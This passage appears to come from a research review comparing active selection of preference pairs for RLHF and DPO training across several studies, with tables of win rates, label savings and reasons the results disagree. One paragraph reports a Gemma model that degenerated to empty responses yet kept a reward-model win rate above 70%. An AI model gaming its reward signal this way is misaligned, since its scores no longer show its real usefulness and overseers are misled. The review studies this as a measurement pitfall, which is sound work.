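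The comparison also depends on inputs that the label count leaves out. The program that chose the pairs started from a published reward model, which had already learned from other preference data. The researchers also tried 12 settings for each active method and kept the best, judged by the same kind of evaluation they reported. This had little effect on the DPO result, because DRTS beat random selection by 8 points. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points, so the best of 12 equally good settings would be only about 1 point above average by luck. Generating all 30 responses per prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for choosing the pairs.

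*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) calculates how each pair would change the policy's parameters and favours pairs that would change them in directions earlier labels did not cover. In each round, it chose 50 pairs from 3,000 candidates. Policies of 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters trained this way generally earned higher average rewards than those trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two earlier active methods. A reward model fitted to human comparisons both labelled the pairs and scored the policies, using only 100 prompts per task. The paper compares rewards at equal numbers of labels and does not give a ratio for the saving in labels.

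In their results, one of the earlier active selection methods did worse than random selection on the 7-billion-parameter model. They also note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models.

### When random questions do as well

Oh and colleagues studied a method closely related to the earlier one that did badly in Lin and colleagues' test. It picks prompts to which the policy gives varied responses, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy. Oh and colleagues compared it with random selection in online DPO, using models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and several judges. Each result is an average over three runs, and both methods used the same number of labels.

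| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Skywork reward model, Qwen 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions, GPT-5-mini, Qwen 7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |

With judges from the GPT-5 family, active selection did worse than random selection in all six comparisons on harmlessness and following instructions, by between 3 and 19 points, although Oh and colleagues describe its benefit as negligible. With GPT-5 as the judge, the actively trained model did slightly worse than the model it started from. A cycle of querying and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it.

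Active selection helped in some unstable cases, such as the Llama runs with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Oh and colleagues suggest that it may prevent failed runs, but their results are mixed. On the instruction-following task, with the same small judge and Llama model, random selection averaged 80.7% with little variation, while active selection averaged 43.9% with a standard deviation of 34 points.

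They also measured accuracy on standard benchmarks, and this showed that a high win rate can be worthless. In one run, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 of its sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate according to the reward model was above 70%. A saving in labels calculated from that win rate would measure how quickly the method had made the model stop answering.

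### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Baseline | Source of labels | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Offline RLHF | Gemini-based reward model | Win rate, same reward model | More than 10-fold |
| Melo and colleagues | Random choice from a fixed pool | People | Prediction of held-out human choices | 1.5-fold on Reddit, 3.1-fold on news |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward models | Full set without active selection | Qwen judge | RewardBench 2 | About 1.5-fold |
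| Melikidze and colleagues, policies | Random pairs from 30 models | Qwen judge | Four benchmarks | 6- to 12-fold |
| Lin and colleagues | Random choice and two active methods | Reward model | Average reward, same reward model | Higher reward at equal labels; no ratio |
| Oh and colleagues | Random choice in online DPO | Reward models and the GPT-5 family | Win rate and benchmark accuracy | Usually none |

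The two results seem to disagree in large part because their baselines differ. The tenfold gain includes the benefit of online training, whereas Oh and colleagues trained both of their methods online, so their comparison leaves that benefit out. Both results could therefore be right, even if choosing questions contributed little to the tenfold gain. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active selection for language models at twofold to fivefold.

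The gain also depends on whether it is measured on reward models or policies. With the same prompts, candidate responses and judge, Melikidze and colleagues' method had a gain of about 1.5 for reward models and at least 6 for policies. The smaller figure is close to Melo and colleagues' result on Reddit, which also concerns reward models. The larger one depends on a pool of 30 models of very different quality, where a learner can find both a good and a poor response to almost any prompt. A single policy's responses are much more alike. Oh and colleagues argue that random pairs of such responses are already informative, which leaves little for active selection to improve.

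That argument doesn't fully explain the difference from Asghari and colleagues, who also used a single model's responses. Model size doesn't explain it either, since the largest models had 7 billion parameters in one study and 9 billion in the other. The difference more likely comes from how the questions were chosen. Asghari and colleagues look for pairs on which 100 plausible reward functions disagree. Oh and colleagues look for pairs with a large difference in the policy's implied reward, but the policy can often already tell which response in such a pair is better. Lin and colleagues criticise the related method they tested for this reason. They say it helps early on, when the estimated rewards are often wrong, but later wastes labels on pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

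The learning algorithm may also matter. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy online without a separate reward model, as online DPO does, and found that this improved only somewhat on offline RLHF. Better questions will not help much if the policy can't make good use of the extra information.

Oh and colleagues also offer the explanation that pretraining leaves modern models with little to learn from preferences, so any reasonable set of labels will do. Lin and colleagues' observation about larger models supports this. Melo and colleagues' results count against it, because their saving was about the same for models with 7 and 140 billion parameters, though they measured predictions rather than behaviour. Neither Oh and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

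A direct test would run the same online algorithm several times with random pairs and several times with pairs chosen by disagreement, and have people or an independent model judge the responses. Asghari and colleagues have already trained both versions. Comparing how many labels each version needs to reach the same win rate, with an interval from the repeated runs, would show how much of the tenfold gain comes from choosing pairs by disagreement.
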